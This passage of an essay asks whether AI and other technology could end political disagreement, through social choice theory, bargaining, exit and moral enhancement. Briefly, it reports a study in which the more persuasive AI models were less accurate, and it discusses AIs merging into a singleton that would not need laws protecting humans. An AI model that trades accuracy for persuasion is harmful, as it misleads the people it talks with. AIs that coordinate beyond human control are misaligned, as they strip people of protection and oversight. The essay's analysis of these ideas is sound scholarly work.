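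Other differences are shrinking. Talhelm notes that modernization generally raises divorce rates and lowers birth rates, and that by one estimate a language dies out every ten days. Education also seems to bring people's values closer to those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna, in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026), compared 268,992 people in 95 countries. People with more education were closer to Western countries in their values but no closer to China, Russia or India, and higher incomes did not have the same effect.

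*Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), a summary from the London School of Economics, reports that educated people were significantly closer culturally to the United States in 70% of the countries surveyed. A believer in convergence could take this as a sign that learning leads people to the same conclusions. Muthukrishna prefers the explanation that schools everywhere still reflect their Western origins and pass on Western values along with knowledge. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because hardly any of the world's universities developed without Western influence. White stresses that educated people around the world still differ a great deal.

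### What happens when people reflect and argue

Professional philosophers reflect longer and more carefully than most people, but they have not agreed on a moral theory. In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), David Bourget and David Chalmers report a survey that 1,785 philosophers answered in 2020. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths. But 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, with some favouring more than one.

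Philosophers agreed much more about some practical questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months was permissible, for example. People with different theories can support the same law, and politics requires agreement only on the law. However, philosophers may agree because they come from similar social backgrounds, and may disagree partly because they build careers by disagreeing with one another.

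In 2019 James Fishkin and his colleagues at Stanford invited more than 500 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend of small-group discussions, with balanced briefing papers and experts to question. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. This is good evidence that some political disagreement comes from ignorance or from never meeting the other side. But people's views on the proposals depended on both facts and values, so the result does not show that anyone's ultimate ends changed.

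Even when people change their minds, better arguments may not be the reason. Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views and publicly credit those who do. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to succeed. Replies that used logic and evidence were slightly less likely to succeed, and direct challenges did worse still. The researchers did not assign the replies at random, so people may have used logic more often with the most stubborn opponents. In a much larger experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If AI brought people to the same opinion, we could not assume they would have reached it with better information.

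The AI systems may not agree with one another either. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, gave five copies of one model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and asked whether to remove each of 600 online comments. In 76 cases, the copies reasoned in similar ways but reached different decisions. Human judges also disagreed most about these cases, though only slightly more than about cases where the copies differed in both reasoning and decision. The experiment suggests that equal intelligence would not remove differences in values once they existed. It does not show that intelligent machines would develop such differences on their own, because the researchers assigned the priorities.

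AI can also help people who disagree find something they can all accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a system, the "Habermas Machine", in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions. The AI drafted a group statement, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved somewhat closer together. But people can endorse a statement because it treats their side fairly, or because they expect nothing better, and still want different things.

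## Whether bargaining or calculation can replace political choice

People who want different things could still avoid politics if they agreed to let a procedure decide for them. Heirs who both want the family house, for example, sometimes each write down a price, and the higher bidder buys the other out. A highly capable AI could do the same for a whole society by learning what everyone wants, predicting the effects of each option and calculating which to choose. Economists and game theorists have studied such procedures for most of a century and have proved a good deal about what people must settle before the calculation can start.

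Suppose two groups must decide whether to preserve, settle or divide an empty region. Group 1 wants wilderness and values these options at 1, 0 and 0.6. Group 2 wants land to live on and values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. These values describe choices under risk, so Group 1's 0.6 means that it would be equally content with dividing the region for certain or with a lottery with a 60% chance of preserving it and a 40% chance of settling it. Anyone who chooses consistently among lotteries has a scale like this, which economists call a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

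### Voting and Arrow's theorem

If the two groups are the same size, a vote between any two options ends in a tie. Adding voters doesn't always help. Suppose group 2 is replaced by two new groups, families and miners, each as large as group 1. The families would like to live beside a park, so they rank dividing first, settling second and preserving last. The miners can use only the whole region, and if they can't have it, they would rather hike there than see it divided, so they rank settling first, preserving second and dividing last. Group 1 still ranks preserving first, dividing second and settling last.

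Group 1 and the miners now outvote the families to put preserving above dividing. Group 1 and the families put dividing above settling. But the families and the miners put settling above preserving, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A committee that votes on two options at a time will choose whichever option it considers last, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. If the committee begins with preserving against dividing, preserving wins and then loses to settling. If it begins with dividing against settling, dividing wins and then loses to preserving.

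The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that methods other than majority voting also have this kind of trouble. He wanted a rule that turns individual rankings into one ranking for the group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he set. Whatever people's preferences are, the rule must produce a ranking that never runs in a circle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. No one may be a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how each person ranks those two. With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all these conditions.

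The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose five people each give 2 points to their favourite option, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, a method that Jean-Charles de Borda studied in 1781. Three of them rank preserving first, settling second and dividing last. The other two rank settling first, preserving second and dividing last. Preserving wins by 8 points to settling's 7. If the other two then falsely rank preserving last, settling wins by 7 points to 6, although everyone still ranks preserving and settling in the same order relative to each other. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule with three or more possible winners, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings, unless the rule uses chance or one person's vote always decides the outcome.

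A faster computer can't find the rule Arrow wanted, because his theorem shows that no such rule exists. He required it to handle any preferences partly because people usually choose a procedure before they know what everyone will want. A machine that had everyone's preferences in advance wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Even if group 1, the families and the miners all knew one another's rankings perfectly, every option could still lose a majority vote to another.

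Scholars disagree about how much Arrow's theorem matters. Some follow the political scientist William Riker, who took it to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent, while others think Arrow asked for too much. The economist Duncan Black showed that circles do not arise if the options can be placed on a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no such line exists for Condorcet's paradox. Only the miners fail to fit the natural line from preserving through dividing to settling, because they prefer both ends to the middle. A dispute over how high to set a tax fits on a line more easily than a dispute over what a region is for.

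### Adding up what people want

Arrow's rule could use only people's rankings, not how strongly they felt. He thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. A few years later, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) gave a reason to add them. He proved that if each person and the group choose consistently among lotteries, and the group prefers an option whenever all its members do, then the group must act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

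In the region, let group 1's weight be *w* and group 2's be 1 − *w*. Preserving scores *w*, settling scores 1 − *w*, and dividing scores 0.6 whatever the weight. Preserving therefore has the highest score if *w* is above 0.6, settling if it is below 0.4, and dividing in between. Somebody must choose the weight before the calculation can be completed, and group 1 has a reason to argue for more than 0.6.

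The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each group gets. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the original version allows some people's votes to count for more than others', so equal weights require a further assumption. Even equal weights are less neutral than they look, because each group's scale runs from 0 to 1 only by convention. If group 2's members are homeless and group 1's would lose a place to hike, someone could reasonably hold that a point for group 2 matters ten times as much as a point for group 1. Group 1's weight is then one eleventh, and the weighted sum favours settling. A machine that could measure feelings might help with the comparison, but its measurements couldn't establish whether stronger feelings ought to win.

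The calculation does narrow the dispute. If leaving the region in limbo is worth 0.3 to each group, it is worse than dividing the region at every weight, so nobody needs to debate it. The groups also don't have to agree on an exact weight, since any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same answer.

Critics also reject some of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose dividing were impossible and the weights were equal. Preserving and settling would each score 0.5, and so would a coin toss between them. A group that met Harsanyi's conditions could not prefer the toss to handing the region to group 1, though many people would think the toss fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that the economist Amartya Sen went further, arguing that Harsanyi's results were hardly relevant to social ethics. Sen argued in part that the way people choose among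 lotteries need not measure how well off they are.

### Bargaining from a fallback

John Nash's theory of bargaining, published in 1950, needs no weights. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Nash set out conditions for a reasonable settlement. No other option should make one side better off without making the other worse off, and the settlement should treat the sides alike if their positions are alike. It should not depend on the units in which each side's utility is measured, or on whether options the sides would have rejected anyway are available. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the option, or lottery over options, with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

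If both groups get nothing when talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, 0). Dividing the region gives each group a utility of 0.6, so the product of their utilities is 0.36. Preserving and settling each give a product of 0, because one group gains nothing, and a coin toss between them gives 0.25. Nash's rule selects the option with the highest product, which is division. Measuring group 2's utility in units a tenth the size would multiply every product by ten and leave the choice unchanged.

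Now suppose group 1 controls the only road into the region and can secure 0.55 for itself without a deal, while group 2 would still get nothing. Dividing the region improves group 1's position by only 0.05, so the product of the two gains falls to 0.03. A lottery that preserves the region with probability *p* and otherwise divides it gives group 1 a gain of 0.05 + 0.4*p* and group 2 a gain of 0.6(1 − *p*). The product is largest when *p* is 0.4375, or about a 44% chance of preserving the region. Group 2 can now expect 0.34 instead of 0.6, although neither group's preferences have changed.

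| Procedure | What the groups must settle first | Result | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Group 1's weight is 0.7 | Preserve | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | Group 1's weight is 0.5 | Divide | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum | Group 1's weight is 0.3 | Settle | 0 | 1 |
| Nash bargaining | Fallbacks are 0 and 0 | Divide | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nash bargaining | Fallbacks are 0.55 and 0 | 44% preserve, 56% divide | 0.78 | 0.34 |

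Power affects the bargain through the fallback, which is what each group gets if they fail to agree. Group 1 can therefore get a better deal by seizing the road, even if it never closes it. Group 1 will call its control of the road a legitimate asset, and group 2 will call it blackmail. A machine can't apply Nash's rule until someone has decided whether that control should count when setting the fallback.

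The groups may also disagree about which bargaining rule to use. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced one of Nash's conditions and derived a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. With group 1 holding the road, their rule raises the chance of preserving to 46%. The difference is small here, but in other cases it can be large enough to cause a dispute. The groups would then need some other way to choose between the rules, because they can't use either one to decide without taking a side.

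### AIs that merge

Some writers expect advanced AIs to bargain only once. In a "value handshake", two AIs with different goals merge into one that pursues a compromise between them. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an example from Scott Alexander, in which an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien AI whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. War would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. If both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, they can base a compromise on those odds instead of fighting. They could divide the universe, but parts of one AI's share might be better suited to the other's product. So they build a single successor whose goal is a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

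The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared the choice to one that companies face. Two companies that merge no longer have to negotiate and enforce contracts with each other, but they have to keep watching managers who may serve their own interests. AIs that merged would only have to check once, while building their successor, that it had the agreed goal. Dai thought a whole society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton. But minds that could only rewrite themselves might need a trusted third party to verify the change, he noted, and the last two minds to merge would have no third party left.

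In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai added that AIs which could merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. Robin Hanson had hoped that people might live off their property in a kind of retirement, protected by the laws that AIs needed to deal with one another. If Dai is right, people could not count on that protection.

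A handshake would end politics between the AIs that took part, because they would merge into one agent. Their human owners would still be separate people with different goals. The terms would also reflect each party's bargaining strength, and a goal that gives weight to both sides' values can still lead to an outcome that serves only one side. If paperclips and thumbtacks take the same resources to make, an AI that values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4 will make only paperclips. In the region, any weight above 0.6 for group 1 leaves group 2 with nothing. At exactly 0.6, preserving, dividing and every lottery between them score the same, so a merged agent would have no reason to pick the lottery that Nash's rule selects. The parties would have to specify that lottery separately in their agreement.

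*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) questions whether AIs could merge in this way. It calls it increasingly plausible that AIs will have no explicit utility functions to combine, and likens AIs reading each other's source code to people studying each other's MRI scans. Better methods of interpreting neural networks might make the code more informative, but until they exist, merging requires a good deal of trust.

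### When the parties predict different things

Dai had assumed that a merged AI would average its parents' beliefs and, separately, their goals. Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) that parties with different beliefs can both expect to do better than this. In his example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If they instead bet on the colour, so that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27.

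The groups could bet on the region in the same way. Suppose group 1 is 90% sure that next winter will be wet, and group 2 is 90% sure that it will be dry. If they agree to preserve the region after a wet winter and settle it after a dry one, each expects 0.9 instead of the 0.6 it would get from dividing the region. No fixed weight produces this agreement, because a fixed weight favours the same option whether the winter is wet or dry.

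Critch's theorem supplies the missing rule. The machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what actually happened. If the groups start with equal weights and the winter is wet, group 1's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and group 2's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the weighted sum favours preserving. If each group had been only 55% sure of its forecast, group 1's weight would have risen to 0.55, and the sum would still favour dividing the region. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, so Harsanyi's fixed sum is a special case.

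Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that the result bears on contracts, treaties and joint ventures as well as robots. It would be an odd way to govern people, because under the shifting weights a group that predicted badly would have less say over everything the machine decided afterwards, and its children might inherit the loss. Citizens who misjudge the economy still have one vote each at the next election. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called agreements like the bet on the winter "spurious unanimity". The groups agree on the bet only because they disagree about the weather, and at least one of them must be wrong about the odds.

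Critch acknowledged that his condition did not guarantee a fair bargain, since a machine that served only one party would also satisfy it. The parties still have to choose their starting weights. Neither will accept a machine that leaves it worse off than it would be alone, so each has a reason to exaggerate how well it could do without the other.

### Bargaining by the million

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute over smoke privately, without a regulator deciding for them. In reality, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result often costs more than the deal is worth. Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, thinks AI could remove most of this cost. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent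 that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents at once.

A parent whose child has asthma could have an agent charge diesel trucks extra to use the street. A truck's agent would pay or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop their prices. Ten thousand residents near a factory could instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting more smoke. Many disputes that now go to the city council would become private transactions, much as Thiel and Isegoria wanted.

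Krier distinguishes negotiations decided by willingness to pay from those in which each person has an equal vote, and he assigns community values such as "neighborhood character" to the second kind. Yet he calls the case of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building "a simple matter of economics" and has the developer buy the neighbours' consent. A rich newcomer would probably prefer to settle such disputes by payment, and a poor tenant by vote. Someone has to choose between the two methods, and that choice will bind people who wanted the other.

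Somebody must also decide who starts with which rights. Krier accepts this and calls it a "constitutional choice". This choice can determine what happens to the region even if bargaining costs nothing. Suppose the region can't be divided and the right to settle it is worth $60 million to group 2. Group 1 is poor and could raise only $40 million to buy the region, but if it already owned the region, it would not sell for less than $100 million. If group 2 starts as the owner, it turns down $40 million and settles the region. If group 1 starts as the owner, it turns down $60 million and preserves it. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics revise them, with agents helping citizens to deliberate.

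Making negotiation easier also does not make people honest. When a buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves, the seller gains by overstating his value and the buyer by understating hers. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, unless a deal is certain in advance to benefit both, no voluntary rule without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more. Suppose each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100 million. Under the best possible rule, the two trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 million higher, and on average they lose about 16% of the gains that honest dealing would bring.

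More intelligent agents would not remove this loss, because a loyal agent would still bluff for its owner. Agents that could prove what their owners would pay might remove it, but an owner who expected to lose from such proof would want an agent that couldn't give it. Competition helps more when there are alternatives. A truck can choose among many streets, so no street owner can overcharge it by much, but a choice that covers the whole region leaves no other region to turn to.

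Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with people who hold out for absurd sums. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment he would accept, and the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says homeowners do best by entering honest figures, because an inflated figure can kill the deal but can't raise anyone's share. This is true only if the payment doesn't depend on the figures people enter. Suppose a developer will pay 100 homeowners $1.5 million, or $15,000 each. A homeowner who honestly wants $50,000 then either blocks a project that the other 99 want or has to accept it for less. In the second case, the club has made a collective decision that binds a dissenter. He may have joined voluntarily, but probably before he knew what anyone would want to build.

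Krier would also tax people on the value they claim for their property, and make coalitions that veto a project compensate everyone the veto harms. Both measures might discourage holdouts, but they require an authority that can force people to pay. A commenter on the essay objected that some of the effort and expense of bargaining is useful because it shows that a person is serious. AI has already made it easy to send employers large numbers of tailored applications, and AI agents could file complaints about smoke or noise just as easily.

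Deals also need an enforcer. Krier would keep courts to deal with companies that refuse to pay, and police to stop people who want to release a pathogen and have no interest in bargaining. But no higher authority can make the state keep its own promises, a problem he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He hopes that public records of every deal and automated audits would discourage rulers from cheating. They probably would, as long as rulers still had to fear what citizens might do with the information. Krier therefore expects a leaner state that guarantees the framework for bargaining, so his scheme would reduce the role of politics but not end it.

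### Why capable rivals might still fight

Rival states have no common court, so they bargain under the threat of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they ever fight, since war is destructive and both sides could agree beforehand on something close to its likely result. Suppose group 1 has a 60% chance of winning a war over the region, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to group 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to group 2. Dividing the region is worth 0.6 to each, so both should prefer it.

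Even if the groups avoid war, the prospect of it still affects the bargain they reach. If they treat 0.5 and 0.3 as their fallbacks, Nash's rule adds a one-in-eight chance of preserving the whole region, because group 1 is stronger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites Fearon's argument and accepts that such compromises favour the powerful, even if this offends our ideas of fairness and democracy.

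Fearon thought that rational leaders could miss such deals if they had private information and a reason to misrepresent it. The earlier comparison of sharing with fighting assumed that the odds were known. But if each group believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 from fighting, and no division or lottery gives both that much. They could compare evidence, but a group that reveals its secret weapon may lose the advantage of having it. Greater intelligence should reduce honest mistakes about the odds, and capable AIs might design an inspector that examined both arsenals and reported only the odds. But new weapons create new secrets, and when technology changes quickly, past wars are a poor guide to the next one.

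Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a hill that two groups hold sacred. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars by itself, since states can add payments or take turns. Greater wealth would allow larger payments, but people don't always want them. In surveys published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found that Israeli settlers and Palestinians who regarded the issues as sacred became more hostile to a peace deal when it included money, and less hostile when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. The groups could also draw lots for the hill, but the loser would have to keep its word.

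Fearon's remaining explanation is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose group 2 is growing, so that in ten years group 1's chance of winning a war will have fallen from 60% to 20%. War would then be worth only 0.1 to group 1, and group 2 could force it to accept little more than that. Group 2 can promise today to keep the region divided, but group 1 knows that group 2 will be able to break the promise later. Group 1 may therefore prefer to fight now, while war is still worth 0.5 to it. Both sides can understand this problem and still be unable to solve it. Rapid progress in AI could make it worse by shifting power faster than changes in armies or populations ever did. A value handshake would solve it if the two sides' AIs could bind themselves permanently to the agreed weights, but group 1 would need to be able to verify that group 2's AI had done so.

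## Whether moving apart or altering minds can remove disagreement

Groups that can't trust each other to keep a bargain might prefer to cut off contact. If one group settled on another planet, neither would need to rely on the other's promises. Alternatively, the groups could stay together if someone altered their minds so that they wanted the same things. Either change would remove one of Cascio's two conditions for politics.

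### Places to go

In his essay for Cato Unbound, Thiel considered three places where people might escape politics. On the internet, people could form communities that ignored national borders, and PayPal's founders had hoped to create a currency that no government controlled. But Thiel conceded that these new worlds were virtual, so the escape might be "more imaginary than real". Space offered limitless room, but rockets had improved so little since the 1960s that he did not expect free societies there before the second half of this century. He considered the technology for settling the ocean less advanced than the internet but much more realistic than space travel, and he was confident that enough people would want to live there.

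Companies have since learned to reuse rockets, which makes launches much cheaper, but everyone in orbit still depends on supplies from Earth. Governments can still interfere with people who settle at sea. The libertarian writer Brian Doherty, in Cato Unbound's *Teaching and Doing Depend on Each Other* (2009), repeated a warning from the political scientist Jason Sorens that a small free society would "annoy or even enrage powerful people". In 2019 the Thai navy removed a floating house off Phuket where an American and his partner had been living, saying it threatened Thailand's sovereignty.

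The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks thought space would favour rebels more than land or sea does. In *A few notes on The Culture*, a 1994 essay about his science fiction, he argued that an army can besiege a rebel town, but a space habitat has to supply nearly all its own needs, so a distant government has little hold over it. The government could blow the habitat up, but it would lose everything the habitat might have produced. Inside the habitat, Banks expected people to depend on one another completely because they share an air supply. He summed this up as "socialism within, anarchy without". If he was right, settling space would reduce politics between habitats but leave the people inside each one with more to decide together.

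Space settlers might find it hard to leave a community. In 2014 a contributor to a futurist mailing list suggested that settlers would move away from local despots. Sandberg (2014), in *Free societies in space*, replied that a lot depends on the "chunkiness" of the technology. A settlement like the International Space Station is small and very fragile, and anyone who quarrels with the commander needs a seat on somebody's ship to leave. In a habitat the size of a country, the same person could move to another town.

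### A world of separate communities

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that no single society could be best for everyone. He listed several dozen people, including Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asked readers to describe a society that would suit them all. He concluded that utopia would have to be a framework in which people could form whatever communities they liked but could not impose them on others. Nozick equated this framework with the minimal state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, such a state protects people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract, but does not redistribute income or try to make people moral. A community within it could redistribute its members' income and enforce moral rules on them, because they had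 agreed to join.

Scott Alexander described a similar world in the blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard discovers an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians start one colony, radical capitalists another, and people who want to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff lounge. A central government called UniGov keeps the peace among the colonies.

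Letting people who disagree live apart would remove a good deal of politics. Many laws bind dissenters only because they live in the same place as everyone else. Dieters and doughnut eaters, for example, don't have to settle who is right if they live on different islands. Separation works less well when people are reluctant to move, or when what happens on one island matters to people on another.

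### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two responses to an organization that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, voting or organizing, which he called voice. Thiel wanted exit to replace voice.

Hirschman argued that exit can also weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway gave poor service even though its customers could send their goods by lorry. He suggested that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so nobody was left to complain loudly. He also noted that people can't entirely leave some things, since parents who take their child out of a bad state school still live among the people it educates. Hirschman later found a case where exit strengthened voice. In 1989 thousands of East Germans fled through Hungary, and their flight encouraged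 others to stay and demonstrate until the regime fell.

Most people don't move to the other countries or frontiers already open to them. Alexander observed that Americans can get a passport cheaply and live next to Canada, whose policies many of them say they prefer, yet hardly any move there. Few even change states for political reasons. He thought that property, friends, family and jobs keep people from moving, so only refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich can easily leave a country. Advanced technology could weaken some of these ties, since people who no longer work have no job to give up, but they would still have to leave their friends.

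Nozick observed that it is more reasonable to tell a newcomer "If you don't like it here, don't join" than to tell someone who has spent most of her life in a place to leave when it changes. He proposed that people who join a community sign a contract that entitles them to compensation if the community changes in specified ways, which they could use to move.

### What separate communities must still settle together

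Suppose one island burns coal and the smoke or the warming harms the others. Alexander's UniGov orders it to stop, and sends an army if it refuses. Nozick also keeps a central authority, to prevent communities from invading one another and to judge conflicts they can't settle peacefully. Either authority must decide what counts as harm, which is difficult. As Alexander himself explained, if only violence and theft count, tobacco advertisements are harmless, but if indirect harms count too, people can claim that almost anything they dislike damages society.

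UniGov therefore takes on more and more duties. It stops islands from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen. It also raises taxes on parents who educate their children on a high-tax island and then move away to avoid paying for the schools. Distance would end disputes over smoke but not the danger of attack. A settlement that could steer asteroids could threaten a whole planet, and its neighbours might be too far away to see what it was building.

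Children are a harder problem, because they never agreed to join. Alexander would have UniGov enforce strict laws on child-rearing and send a teacher to tell every child about the other islands. Anyone who wanted to leave could ask at a UniGov embassy for a free flight out. Nozick also thought that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but saw that a strict community might not want them to hear about a place of "great sexual freedom" a hundred miles away. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* objects that no uniform standard of education may suit every community, and that a state which sets one could prescribe the "correct" view on disputed moral questions. But a girl whose parents control everything she learns may not know that she can leave. A common authority has to choose between her interest in knowing and her parents' wishes, and its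 choice binds both. Distance makes leaving harder, because a child born light years from the next settlement might be old before she reached it.

Real frontiers have good sites and bad ones, whereas Alexander's wizard always has another island to offer. A few ridges near the Moon's south pole get sunlight for most of the year and lie close to craters that appear to contain ice, so settlers who need power and water will want the same ridges. More territory helps people who just need somewhere good to live, but not group 1, which wants this particular region left wild. Someone must decide who may use a contested site and then protect the winner's claim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory on the Moon, but governments still disagree about what private companies may own there.

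People may also object to what another community does entirely within its own borders. Nozick held that nonconformists don't violate someone's rights merely because knowing they exist makes her unhappy. This is a good answer to someone who dislikes her neighbours' diet or religion, but not to someone who thinks they are keeping slaves, because she is complaining on the slaves' behalf. Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, though he acknowledged that other writers disagreed. UniGov would presumably free such a slave, since it destroys any city that stops people from leaving. The two frameworks therefore conflict on voluntary slavery, and communities would have to choose one before living under it.

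Distance makes it harder to intervene. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star. If abolitionists can do nothing about a distant slave colony, they disagree with it but have no politics with it, because no decision binds both. Once they can send a fleet, they must decide among themselves whether to send it, and the colony will have to live with the result.

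Nozick did not assume "that the political realm will wither away" under his framework, because he doubted that any set of principles was obvious and complete enough to settle every case. Alexander's scheme also depends on people being loyal to the framework. He imagined Christians and atheists who oppose each other only as rival parties in one country do, and who are both proud of the Archipelago. People who think their own faith should rule every island would not feel this pride, and nothing in the framework would create it.

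### The case for moral enhancement

Altering people's biology might remove disagreements that persuasion can't. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for such changes in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), though their aim was to prevent catastrophe rather than to end politics. They argued that human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools. We care most about our families and the near future, and feel little responsibility for harm we cause together with millions of others. But modern weapons allow a few people to kill millions, and ordinary consumers are jointly changing the climate. Voters with these feelings are unlikely to elect a government that asks them to make large sacrifices for foreigners or future generations.

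Persson and Savulescu thought that moral education had worked too slowly over thousands of years to meet these dangers in time, so they wanted scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In a 2008 article, they argued that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to take it.

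The evidence that such treatments are possible is weak. In a 2005 experiment, people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin entrusted more money to strangers, but a larger study in 2020 found no such effect overall. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues tested the antidepressant citalopram with a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Volunteers who took the drug rejected fewer unfair offers, though observers could disagree about whether to call them more forgiving or easier to exploit.

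The philosopher John Harris objected that goodness requires the freedom to do wrong, and preferred better reasoning and education. Persson and Savulescu answered that naturally kind people are no less free than selfish ones, and that a treatment could make more people kind in the same way. They also imagined a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the intention of anyone about to commit a grave wrong such as murder. They conceded that people would no longer be free to commit such wrongs, but thought the loss could be worthwhile.

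Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, was more concerned about the power of whoever did the enhancing. He argued that people are unfree if others can alter their intentions at will, even if those others never do so. He also argued that calling a drug's effects moral improvement assumes a disputed theory of morality. Alcohol and ecstasy can make people friendlier too, but hardly anyone thinks they make people more moral.

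Greater altruism would reduce conflicts of interest but not disputes between altruists, like the one between the orphan's two aunts. Even identical desires would not always prevent conflict. Immanuel Kant repeated a joke about King Francis I of France, who supposedly said that he and the emperor Charles V agreed perfectly because both wanted Milan. Parents who all want their own child to come first have the same desire in one sense, but they can't all get what they want. Altering their minds would remove the conflict only if it made each parent indifferent to whose child wins.

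### Who would choose the new values

People can reach agreement through reasons or through an intervention that bypasses reasoning. Someone who supports a vaccine because of a trial would change her mind if she learned that the trial was fraudulent, but someone who supports it because a surgeon altered her brain might support it whatever the trial had found. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because parents shape their children's values before the children can assess an argument, and a drug that calms anger might help an adult listen to one. But a drug that only improves concentration leaves open what the person will conclude, while a treatment designed to make everyone accept a particular law sets the conclusion in advance.

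Somebody would have to choose which values such a treatment would instill while people still disagreed. A majority could impose its values on the minority, or a few experts could impose theirs on everyone. Neither could justify the choice by everyone's later approval, since the treatment would produce that approval whatever values were chosen. Nozick argued that people who want to force a corrupt public into a good pattern are obviously fallible themselves, so he expected few people to trust them with that power.

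Individuals could instead choose for themselves, and taking a pill to control one's own temper is not political. But people who choose separately have no particular reason to choose the same values. Nozick discussed a similar arrangement for genetic engineering, a "genetic supermarket" where parents order the traits they want for their children. He thought its great virtue was that nobody would decide centrally what kind of people there should be. He left open whether parents' choices would converge on a few types.

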